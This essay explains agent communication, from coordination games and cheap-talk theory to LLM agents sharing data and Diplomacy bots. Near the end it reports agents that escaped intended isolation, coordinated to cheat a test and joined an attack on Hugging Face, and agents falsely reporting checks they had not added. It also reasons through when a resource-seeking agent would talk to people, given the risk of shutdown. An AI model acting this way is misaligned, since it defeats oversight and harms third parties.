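Ann and Ben are on the same team, and each privately tosses a coin. They win a prize *P* if they both walk to the correct door, which is the left door if the coins match and the right door if they differ.

When Ann sees heads, Ben's coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so she has learned nothing about which door to choose. Ben is in the same position. No plan can therefore win more than half the time, even for an agent as capable as AIXI. They can win half the time by agreeing beforehand that both will always go left.

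Now suppose they can send messages at a cost of *c* each. Ann tells Ben what she tossed, Ben replies, and they always win. This leaves them with *P* − 2*c*, compared with an average of *P*/2 if they stay silent, so talking pays when *c* is below *P*/4. For a prize of £100, they should talk if each message costs less than £25.

Ann's message is worth nothing without Ben's reply. Ben would know which door to choose, but Ann would still be guessing, so they would still win only half the time. An agent that judged each message separately might wrongly conclude that sending them was a waste of money.

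If Ann can watch Ben walk and follow him, he doesn't need to reply. They then keep *P* − *c*, and talking is worthwhile as long as *c* is below *P*/2. Ben would walk to the door anyway, so his walking isn't communication, just as the burglar's footprints aren't.

### Signalling through actions and traces

Ann may not need to send a message either. If Ben can see her, she can step left for heads or right for tails before they set off. The step takes a moment, but that loss may be smaller than *c*. The step is communication because she takes it to inform Ben. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) uses the term "implicit communication" when agents pass on information through their ordinary actions, and "explicit communication" when they have special actions for sending messages.

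Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build nests without a leader. In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues gave Argentine ants a bridge to food with a short branch and a long one. Ants leave scent as they walk and tend to follow it. Those that took the short branch got back sooner, so scent built up there faster and attracted more ants. Soon most of the ants used the short branch, although no ant had compared the two. A trace remains after the agent that left it has gone, so agents can coordinate without meeting.

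The best-known mathematical example of signalling through action is Witsenhausen's counterexample, published in 1968. It can be illustrated by a crane with two operators who can't talk to each other. The operator on the ground can see exactly where the load is but is penalised for every move. The other, in the cab, can move the load without penalty but sees it through fog, with a typical error of 1 metre. The load typically starts about 5 metres to the left or right of its target. The total penalty is 0.04 times the square of the distance that the ground operator moves the load, plus the square of the load's final distance from the target.

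Engineers had expected the best rules for such problems to be linear, such as "move the load 4 per cent of the way to the target". With these numbers, the best linear rules have an average cost of about 0.96. Witsenhausen proved that other rules can do better. In one such rule, the ground operator puts the load exactly 5 metres left or right of the target, whichever is closer to where it started. The cab operator can easily tell these two positions apart in the fog, and moves the load 5 metres back to the target. The average cost is then about 0.40, and later researchers reduced it to about 0.17 by using more positions.

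If the load starts 2 metres to the right, the ground operator pushes it 3 metres further away. This makes the load's position easier for the cab operator to read, though it might look like a mistake.

*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) recounts the engineer John Doyle's objection that real operators could just use a radio. In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) accept that a perfect radio would make signalling through the load pointless if its messages arrived before the cab operator could see the load move. But real channels are noisy, and Grover and Sahai found that signalling through the load can then outperform the radio by an arbitrarily large factor, because the ground operator can simplify the load's position before the cab operator has to find it.

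The two methods work best together. Suppose there are marks a metre apart in eight repeating colours. The ground operator moves the load to the nearest mark and radios its colour, which takes only 3 bits. Marks of the same colour are 8 metres apart, so the cab operator can tell which one it is even with a blurred view. The radio carries only what the cab operator can't see. Grover and Sahai show that this kind of plan can be far better than one that sends the same information by both methods. When they wrote, nobody had found the optimal plan for the original problem, and researchers were still extending the problem in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026).

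### Planning for agents that see different things

Messages can also make planning easier. A lone agent can wait until it has seen something and then work out how to respond. If two agents, Ann and Ben, can't talk, Ann's best response depends on what Ben will do, which depends on what he has seen. So they have to work out their responses to every possible case jointly and in advance.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000) that this makes planning much harder. The problem for one agent is among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. With two or more agents, it is among the hardest in NEXP, where even writing down a solution can take exponentially long. The best exact methods for one agent take exponential time in the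 worst case, and those for two probably take doubly exponential time. For scale, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and 2 to the power of 1,024 has 309 digits.

The proof uses a game in which two players, Ann and Ben, are questioned separately. Both know which types of floor tile may lie next to each other. Each is shown one square of a huge floor, without seeing the other's, and has to name a tile for it. They lose if they have the same square and name different tiles, or if they have neighbouring squares and name tiles that don't fit. To be sure of winning, they have to agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole floor. If each coordinate has 10 binary digits, the floor has more than a million squares, but revealing the two positions takes only 40 steps. If Ann and Ben could talk, they could compare their squares and choose two tiles that fit, so they might win even when no tiling of the whole floor exists.

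In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved that free communication removes this extra difficulty if the agents share one goal and messages arrive instantly and without errors. Telling teammates everything is then at least as good as staying silent or lying, because teammates who know more can still do whatever they would have done knowing less. Once everyone shares everything, the team can plan like one agent with many sensors, so the problem is back in PSPACE. Messages make no difference if every agent can already see the whole situation, or if no agent can see anything.

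If messages cost something, the worst case is as hard as it was without them. The team now also has to plan when to talk. A rule of thumb is to send a message if

*τ* × *M* > *C*

where *τ* is the probability that silence leads to a mix-up, *M* is the cost of the mix-up and *C* is the cost of the message. Suppose two flatmates are both looking for a birthday cake, and one buys a cake for £20. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will buy one too, silence costs £6 on average, so a text message is well worth sending.

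Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM, a program that coordinates teams by this rule, sends unnecessary messages in many kinds of situation. Their own rule is more accurate but has to consider every way events might unfold. With 10 possible situations and 10 possible combinations of observations at each step, 10 steps can unfold in 10²⁰ ways, so deciding whether to send a message can easily take more work than sending it.

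The best time to send a message also depends on the penalty for sending it. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) describes two robots that are trying to meet and can tell each other where they are. In one case, they should communicate at step 4 if the penalty is 1 unit, but wait until step 9 if it is 10. Al-Husseini and colleagues add that what agents do can affect whether they can communicate later. In their example, aircraft and boats evacuate patients while communications are unreliable, so a pilot has to consider who will be in contact after each flight.

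### How signals get their meaning

So far Ann and Ben have already known what each other's messages mean. Conventions don't always need an agreement, which matters for agents without a language because they would seem to need one to discuss what their messages mean. The philosopher Bertrand Russell illustrated this difficulty by joking about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of a convention formed without an agreement, in which two men in a rowing boat fall into the same rhythm without promising each other anything.

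In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis showed how signals could get their meaning in a similar way. In one version of his signalling game, a lookout sees whether raiders are coming by land or by sea, and lights a red or a green lamp. The villagers see only the lamp, and guard either the road or the harbour. Red for land and green for sea works perfectly, and so does the reverse. Once either code is in use, nobody gains by departing from it. The *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that Lewis assumed the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other.

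Skyrms showed in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that natural selection can establish a signalling code without rational players. Suppose that, by chance, slightly more lookouts use red for land than for sea. Villagers who respond to red by guarding the road then do slightly better and become more common, which favours lookouts who use red for land. If the two dangers are equally likely, a working code evolves from almost any starting point.

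A code is less certain to evolve if one danger is much more common than the other. If raiders come by land nine times in ten, villagers who always guard the road succeed 90 per cent of the time. If most lookouts light lamps at random, villagers who act on the lamps succeed only half the time, so they die out and a code may never develop. Occasional random changes in behaviour solve this problem if the more common danger makes up less than about 78 per cent of cases. A code for a rare danger can also evolve if the danger is serious enough, which may help to explain alarm calls.

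With three equally likely dangers and three signals, 4.7 per cent of simulated populations got stuck using one signal for two of the dangers and succeeded only two-thirds of the time. When the simulations included random changes in behaviour, every population ended up with a nearly perfect code.

Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found in *David Lewis in the lab* that small groups of people playing these games quickly settled on what each signal meant, as artificial agents often do.

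In codes like these, each signal stands for one situation. A lookout who had to report any of 10 types of raider, from any of 10 directions, in any of 10 strengths, would need 1,000 signals. With a rule for combining words, 30 words would be enough, and the villagers would understand combinations they had never heard. So agents have more reason to develop something like language when they need to report many different situations, especially new ones.

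### When interests conflict

Unlike Ann and Ben, many agents have reasons to lie to each other. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things, and their model is still the standard one.

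Suppose a car needs repairs costing anywhere from nothing to £1,000, with every amount equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly what the car needs but doesn't know how much that is. The mechanic does know, and wants the owner to spend £50 more. The owner is aware of the mechanic's preference. In the model's units, where the £1,000 range is 1, the mechanic's bias is 1/20.

The mechanic can't simply state the true amount and be believed. If the owner believed every figure, the mechanic would add £50. The owner would then start subtracting £50, and the mechanic would add more. Vague messages can survive, however, because exaggerating with a vague message may raise the spending by too much:

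| What the car needs | What the mechanic reports | What the owner spends |
|---|---|---|
| Under £133 | "a little" | £67 |
| £133 to £467 | "a fair amount" | £300 |
| Over £467 | "a lot" | £733 |

After each message, the owner spends the amount in the middle of the range. If the car needs £133, the mechanic would like the owner to spend £183, which is halfway between £67 and £300, so the mechanic doesn't mind which of the first two messages to send. If the car needs less, "a little" brings the spending closer to what the mechanic wants, and if it needs more, "a fair amount" does, so the mechanic has no reason to lie.

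A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains why the ranges get wider. Each one has to be longer than the one before by four times the bias, here £200, or the mechanic would be tempted to claim the higher range. This limits how many ranges can fit. With *k* different messages, the bias must be below

1 / (2*k*(*k* − 1))

A bias of 1/20 allows three messages but not four, which need a bias below 1/24. Only two messages work once the bias reaches 1/12, and no message conveys anything once it reaches 1/4. If the mechanic wants an extra £250 or more, the owner should ignore the mechanic and spend £500.

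Even three vague messages reduce the owner's typical error from about £289 to about £126. They also benefit the mechanic, who would rather the owner overspend or underspend by a little than by a lot.

The limit comes from the conflict of interest, so making both sides cleverer doesn't help. The model already assumes that both are perfectly rational. It also assumes that the owner knows exactly how biased the mechanic is. A real customer may not know this, which gives a capable adviser more scope to mislead.

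Evidence can overcome the limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a mechanic can photograph a worn brake pad but can't fake the picture, an owner who gets no photograph will suspect that the pad is fine, so silence also conveys information.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent can often infer what others would otherwise have to tell it. Suppose the coins in the door game aren't quite random, and Ann and Ben can each predict the other's toss nine times in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they win 81 per cent of the time without talking. A message and a reply raise their chances by only 19 percentage points, so talking is worthwhile only if each message costs less than about a tenth of the prize, instead of a quarter. If they can predict 99 tosses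 in 100, the limit falls to about a hundredth. Better eyesight has a similar effect, since Ann needs no reply if she can see where Ben is going.

An agent can predict what another has seen only if it has evidence to predict from. Greater intelligence doesn't help it predict random coin tosses, so messages reporting the results remain just as useful. The same is true of a well-chosen password, or anything else one agent has seen that left no evidence available to others.

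Greater capability can also make messages more valuable. Traffic news is useful to a driver only if they know another route, and a page of chemistry is more useful to an agent that can make what the page describes.

Distance makes observation harder and messages slower. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. A more capable rover needs fewer instructions from Earth because it can decide for itself how to get round a boulder. But people on Earth, however clever, can't work out what the rover found under the boulder unless it reports back.

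Copies of the same program can coordinate on many things without talking, because they know how the others reason. If they all want the same outcome, they also have no reason to lie to each other. But they start to differ as soon as they see different things. Suppose 1,000 copies search a million files for a single fault, with 1,000 files each, at one file a minute. On average, one of them finds the fault after about 500 minutes. The others can't infer this from their shared code, so without a message they would waste about 500,000 minutes of computing in total. A single broadcast, or a mark in a shared file that they all check, would save nearly all of it.

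Even identical copies can want different outcomes. If each seeks its own reward, they can have as much reason to mislead each other as the mechanic and the owner do.

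## Do AI agents start to communicate when nobody tells them to?

Two agents that would benefit from exchanging messages may never do so, because they first have to discover that a signal can carry information. Researchers have studied whether agents make this discovery when they start with no language and learn only from reward. They have also studied agents built on large language models, which can already write a message but may not send one unless told to.

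### How a code forms

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on a well-known riddle. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch, and can also announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true and all die if it is false. They have no other way to communicate. The networks got a reward of 1 for a true announcement and −1 for a false one, and nobody told them what the light should mean.

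With three prisoners, the networks solved the riddle within 5,000 games. After the second day, they used the light to record whether one or two prisoners had visited. The riddle was much harder with four prisoners, since each prisoner had 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible ways to play. Four separate networks that learned from reward alone did no better than networks that had no light.

Foerster and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler game, which resembles Ann and Ben's two doors. Suppose Ann sees her coin and then turns a lamp on or off. Ben sees the lamp and his own coin, and he alone chooses a door. A correct choice earns them 1 and a wrong one −1. At first Ben's choices have nothing to do with the lamp, so Ann earns 0 on average whether she lights it or not. As long as Ann lights it at random, Ben gains nothing by watching it. A code can start only if Ann happens to favour one setting for heads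 while Ben happens to respond to the lamp.

The researchers got round this by connecting the networks during training. In the lamp game, the lamp would have a continuous range of brightness. The software would calculate how a slightly brighter or dimmer lamp would have changed Ben's error, and use the result to correct Ann's network. After training, it would round the brightness to on or off. This method, with one network shared by all the prisoners, did best on the four-prisoner riddle. In another task, two networks each received a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit, sending one bit at a time. The connected networks developed a binary code for the digits, while those that learned from reward alone failed.

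Random noise in the channel was essential. It drowned out small differences between values, so the networks settled on two that were clearly separate. Without noise, they used values around the middle of the range, which became ambiguous when the software rounded them. Foerster and colleagues think this may be relevant to the old question of why human language is made of distinct units.

Nobody told these networks what to say, but the researchers gave them a channel, a shared reward and a task that was hard to do without communicating. Engineers have since tried many other arrangements. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) compares 29 publications and concludes that no single method suits every problem.

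### What gives a code structure

A code can work perfectly without resembling a language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* with a question-and-answer game. One network sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four patterns and one of four shapes, such as a green dotted square. The other has to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each question and answer is a single symbol with no meaning at the start.

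The networks trained on 80 per cent of the 64 possible objects, and always learned to get those right. The researchers then tested them on the objects they had never seen, under three sets of rules:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Can the answerer remember the first question? | Both properties right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

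With 64 symbols, the answering network mostly named the whole object, whatever the question. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red filled triangle. Like a shop's stock numbers, these codes identify every known object but don't help with a new one.

The networks had twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one per colour, pattern and shape, but they used them so that the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. The symbols got fixed meanings only when the researchers cut their number to four and erased the answering network's memory between questions. "1" then always meant blue in reply to a question about colour, and triangle in reply to one about shape. The networks could now describe many new objects by combining symbols they already had.

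Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, got a more language-like result by putting the agents in a simulated space. The agents could move around, look at things and utter up to 20 symbols. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a particular landmark. They developed separate symbols for landmarks, actions and agents, and combined them. They usually uttered the symbol for "go" first, since the listener could set off before hearing where to go. When there was only one landmark, they never developed a symbol for it.

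The structure came partly from a penalty on large vocabularies and partly from training on many different situations at once. An added reward for correctly predicting other agents' goals encouraged clear messages. When the agents had no symbols, they pointed or guided each other instead, and when they couldn't do that either, one might push another to the right place.

Mordatch and Abbeel also describe a theory that human language got its structure because children hear only some of the sentences their parents could say and have to guess the rest. Rules that help them guess correctly survive from one generation to the next. A pair of networks that trains together and never has to teach a newcomer lacks this pressure to develop structured language.

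### A team that sent no messages

Some teams can do very well without any communication code. In Dota 2, a video game, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Human professionals talk throughout a match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which had no channel for messages. OpenAI Five still beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. These games used only 17 of the 117 characters.

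Five copies of one network each controlled one character. The game shows every player whatever any teammate can see, so the copies received almost the same information and had little information to share. Their plans could still differ, but they had trained together for ten months and could observe each other's moves.

The copies also had to be rewarded for helping each other. OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit" to control how much they shared their rewards. At 0, each copy gets only what its own character earns. At 1, each gets the team's average, so if one earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, they all get 2. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), OpenAI kept the setting low at first, which made it easier for each copy to learn basic skills, and raised it later to favour the team.

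### Five copies and a message board

Agents built on language models don't have to invent a language, so the question is whether they use the one they have to communicate when nobody tells them to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this, and covers 13 models from five companies.

In each run, five copies of one model worked at the same time in private workspaces. Each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. A function took six numbers and returned one, but only three of the six made any difference. An agent could choose inputs and see the outputs, with a limit of eight queries per function in the main test. It then wrote a program to predict the outputs for 4,096 new inputs. The score for each function was

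1 / (1 + *E*)

where *E* is the average squared error. A perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5.

The instructions gave each agent its own average score as its objective. In half of the runs, they included one more sentence saying that a shared message board was available, and the agents had tools to read it and post to it. The instructions did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation. But all five copies had the same eight functions, so pooling their data could give them up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

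| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
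| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |

Models that did better when working alone tended to post more, and OpenAI's four models rank in the same order on both measures. But ability doesn't fully explain how much a model posts. Opus did about as well alone as Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet its copies never posted in ten runs. Argon and Fable had similar scores alone, but Argon posted six times as much as Fable.

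Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much. The other models that posted messages changed about as little as the four that posted nothing, so their changes may well be due to chance. Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, overtaking Sol and Astra, although it posted fewer messages than Astra.

The timing and content of the messages may explain this. In one run described by Eichhorn and colleagues, the Astra agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries, so they had few left to plan. In the matching Argon run, one agent asked the others early on to "please HOLD your queries". The others waited for it to find out which inputs mattered, then divided the remaining queries between them. One agent suggested which inputs interacted, two others built models of the interactions, and another combined their work with everyone's data.

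In most runs, Fable's agents looked at the empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. By then the other agents had often stopped reading the board, so the summary came too late to help them.

### When the models posted

Eichhorn and colleagues took their predictions from research on how people and animals learn from each other. An animal should rely more on others when learning alone takes more effort, and when the others face the same problem. For five of the models, the researchers therefore varied the number of queries from 4 to 32 and the number of shared functions from 0 to 8.

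Luna never posted. The other four models posted more on average when their copies shared functions, though the effect was statistically clear only for Astra and, at some query limits, for Sol. The Sol agents didn't know in advance which functions they shared, and with 16 queries they posted about the same number of messages before first reading one from another agent, whether they shared functions or not. After that, they posted another 8 or so per run if they shared none and another 32 or so if they shared all eight. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent told another that their values didn't match and then stopped posting.

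Terra and Fable posted more when the query limit was lower, as the theory predicts, but Sol and Astra posted most with a limit of 8 or 16. With only four queries, Sol and Astra often asked for general advice and failed to notice that they were working on the same functions. A low limit also gave each agent less data to share. With 32 queries, the benefit of the board largely disappeared, and one Sol agent noted that 32 was "probably enough". This fits the calculation of what a message is worth, since data that an agent can easily collect itself has little value.

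The experiment made communication easy. Posting a message didn't use up any queries, the agents had no reason to lie, and all five were copies of the same model. The researchers also didn't test whether a model that stayed silent, such as Opus, would answer a message from a different model.

### A note in a shared folder

In a further test, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board and its tools. The agents instead had access to a shared folder that their instructions didn't mention. The folder contained a note in which a fictitious "Agent 006" asked, "Can we share datasets via files?"

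When the limit was four or eight queries, some Sol and Astra agents left messages every time. Terra wrote fewer and Fable hardly any. Some Fable agents considered the note irrelevant to their task or possibly untrustworthy. In Luna's runs, 149 of 150 agents came across the note and none replied.

The researchers had instructed all the agents to explore their whole workspace and read the files in it, so the agents were likely to find the note. The only request to communicate was in the note. When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to start an exchange. So these models were much more likely to reply than to make first contact.

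### When talking didn't help

Agents that do talk may gain nothing from it. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same code. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same lines. The agents knew about each other and could exchange messages at any time. Afterwards the researchers merged the two versions and tested both features.

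Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded in building two features about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

Taking away the message tool made no significant difference to success, even though agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages when they had it. For most models, messaging did reduce the number of clashing edits. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn had clashes in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the rest. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't make two features work together. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, and failed.

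Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In another 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26 per cent were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

The newer model probably explains part of the contrast with Argon, but the tasks also differ. An agent that receives a measured value of a hidden function can use it immediately and test it against its own data. A promise about code in another agent's workspace is useful only if that agent keeps it, and its partner cannot check until the end.

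### A scratchpad with two owners

Agents can also help each other without meaning to communicate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and one shared store for notes. The instructions described the store as a place to save intermediate work and didn't mention other agents.

Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the sum of the digits of 659838, which is 39, by a number it didn't have. Its partner could work out that number, 34, from the digits of 861298, but didn't have the 39. Each agent saved its own result, looked at the store again, found the number it was missing and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

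In the main experiment, Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written description, got the same result. In a follow-up, Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions, and the number of runs in which agents read each other's entries fell from 50 to 1 in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked at the store when they started, when it was empty, but they didn't look again after their partner had written something. When each agent had its own store, no pair got the right answer.

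Other models mostly failed at an earlier step, saving a result. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on the shared problem did so in only 1 of 50 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 9, so their partners usually had nothing to find. When the researchers put the results in the store beforehand, Sonnet agents found and used them almost every time.

An agent that saves a number for its own later use isn't communicating. Saving the number is closer to stigmergy, like the ants' scent trails. Abrahamsson and colleagues measured only whether agents read each other's entries, and say they didn't test what the writer intended. Their results show that an ordinary instruction about checking one's work can determine whether agents coordinate, even though it doesn't mention coordination.

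### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents communicated on a far larger scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened.

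Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. One agent started it by asking for help with a task that an error in the test had made impossible. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and one of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The agents mostly asked questions and made requests at first, and later mostly shared information and ideas.

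The agents chose names for themselves, and some with identical tasks formed teams. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to other agents. The agents developed common terms for managing the work, such as "HOLD" and "VETO". Many were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The investigators' breakdown of the messages is approximate because there was so much material that they had to rely on AI to sort it.

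The number of agents could explain why somebody made the first move in July but nobody did in the empty folder. If one agent in 5,000 would start a message board, groups of five would produce one in about one run in a thousand, while 20,000 agents would have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one. The others would only have to reply, as Sol and Astra readily did when they found a note. The agents in July also had much longer to work, and many had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly.

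### What the models had already read

All of these language models had learned from human text, which is full of people asking for help, sharing out work and answering notes. A model might post on a message board because people do, without having worked out that replies could raise its score. Fable's final summaries look like an example of this. Argon's requests served a clearer purpose, but Argon had already learned how to make requests that the other copies would understand. An optimising system without language would first have to overcome the problem of Ann's lamp. How often Astra posts is therefore weak evidence of how often such a system would try to communicate.

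Training on human text can't fully explain the models' behaviour, since Opus and Haiku were also trained on it and stayed silent. Companies then train their models further in different ways, which may affect whether a model treats a message from a stranger as an opportunity or a risk.

The agents that learned from reward alone had no human text to imitate, but their designers had usually built them a channel for messages. A better test would be to give such agents private information and a world in which they can move objects or leave marks, but no message channel, and see whether they begin to use the marks as signals. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents, which began pointing when they had no symbols, are the closest example here, although their training rewarded them for making their goals clear.

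## What does language gain an agent that lives among people?

An agent that works among people depends on them in ways it doesn't depend on copies of itself. People own the computers it runs on, pay for the electricity and can switch it off. With a few words, the agent can also get them to do things that would otherwise take it a great deal of work.

### Why almost any goal might lead to talking

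Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Language isn't on his list, but it follows from the list wherever people control the resources, because an agent can use it to persuade them to share. For example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi needs computers, and it could get them by writing a good grant application instead of working out how to build a chip factory.

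The same reasoning can count against talking. Bostrom points out that an agent has no reason to acquire an ability whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. An agent with its own factories and robots needs little from people, and asking them for something may draw attention to the agent.

Suppose an agent wants as many data centres as possible. If it asks people for another one, there is a 10 per cent chance that they agree and a 2 per cent chance that they become alarmed and shut down everything it has. An agent with one data centre should ask, because asking raises its average number of data centres from 1 to 1.08. An agent with nine has more to lose and should not ask, even if it is just as good at talking, because asking lowers its average from 9 to 8.92.

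An agent that wants to avoid notice has a reason not to speak, but it still has a reason to understand language for as long as people can interfere with it. Reading people's messages alarms nobody and helps the agent predict what they will do.

### Diplomacy without words

The board game Diplomacy is a useful comparison because people play it both with and without negotiation. Seven players compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of Europe, and a player wins by getting 18. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. In the ordinary game, players negotiate in private before each move, but their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3 per cent on average.

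Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version it beat top human players easily, with 78 per cent of the points after a correction for luck. The seven-player game went differently. The researchers put one program among six copies of another, including SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games:

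| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that can't be beaten on average works against anybody. With seven players, an agent needs allies, and an order to support an ally works only if it exactly matches the ally's move. France might attack while Germany supports, or the other way round, and either works if both expect it. DORA had practised only with copies of itself, so it had learned their conventions rather than those of human players, like a skilled British driver who keeps driving on the left in France. The second DORA differed only in its random starting point, yet the two couldn't cooperate either.

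A Go player can benefit from breaking with convention because it doesn't need its opponent's help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by self-play. He says it rediscovered the corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own, which top players now study.

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with human habits. It first learned to imitate recorded human games. During self-play, it then looked for moves that maximised

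*u* − *λD*

where *u* is the expected reward, *D* measures how far its play departs from the human imitation, and *λ* sets how much that matters. The program assumed that other players had a range of values of *λ*, but used a very low one for itself. It therefore expected fairly human behaviour from others and chose strong replies to it.

The researchers tested the programs in 200 no-press games, each with one program and six people from a pool of 62. DORA's average score was 13 per cent, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent and ranked first and third, although the margins of error were too wide to show that they were better than the best people. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate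 with.

So an agent can learn to cooperate with people without talking to them, if it has enough records of what people do. A spoken language is a much more elaborate convention. Bakhtin and colleagues remark that agents trained only by self-play with an open message channel would almost certainly not develop English.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Later in 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game with negotiation. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a planning program that predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose moves for Cicero and suggestions for its partner. A language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games turned these into a message. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy. The messages were largely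 honest because they were based on moves that Cicero intended to make.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

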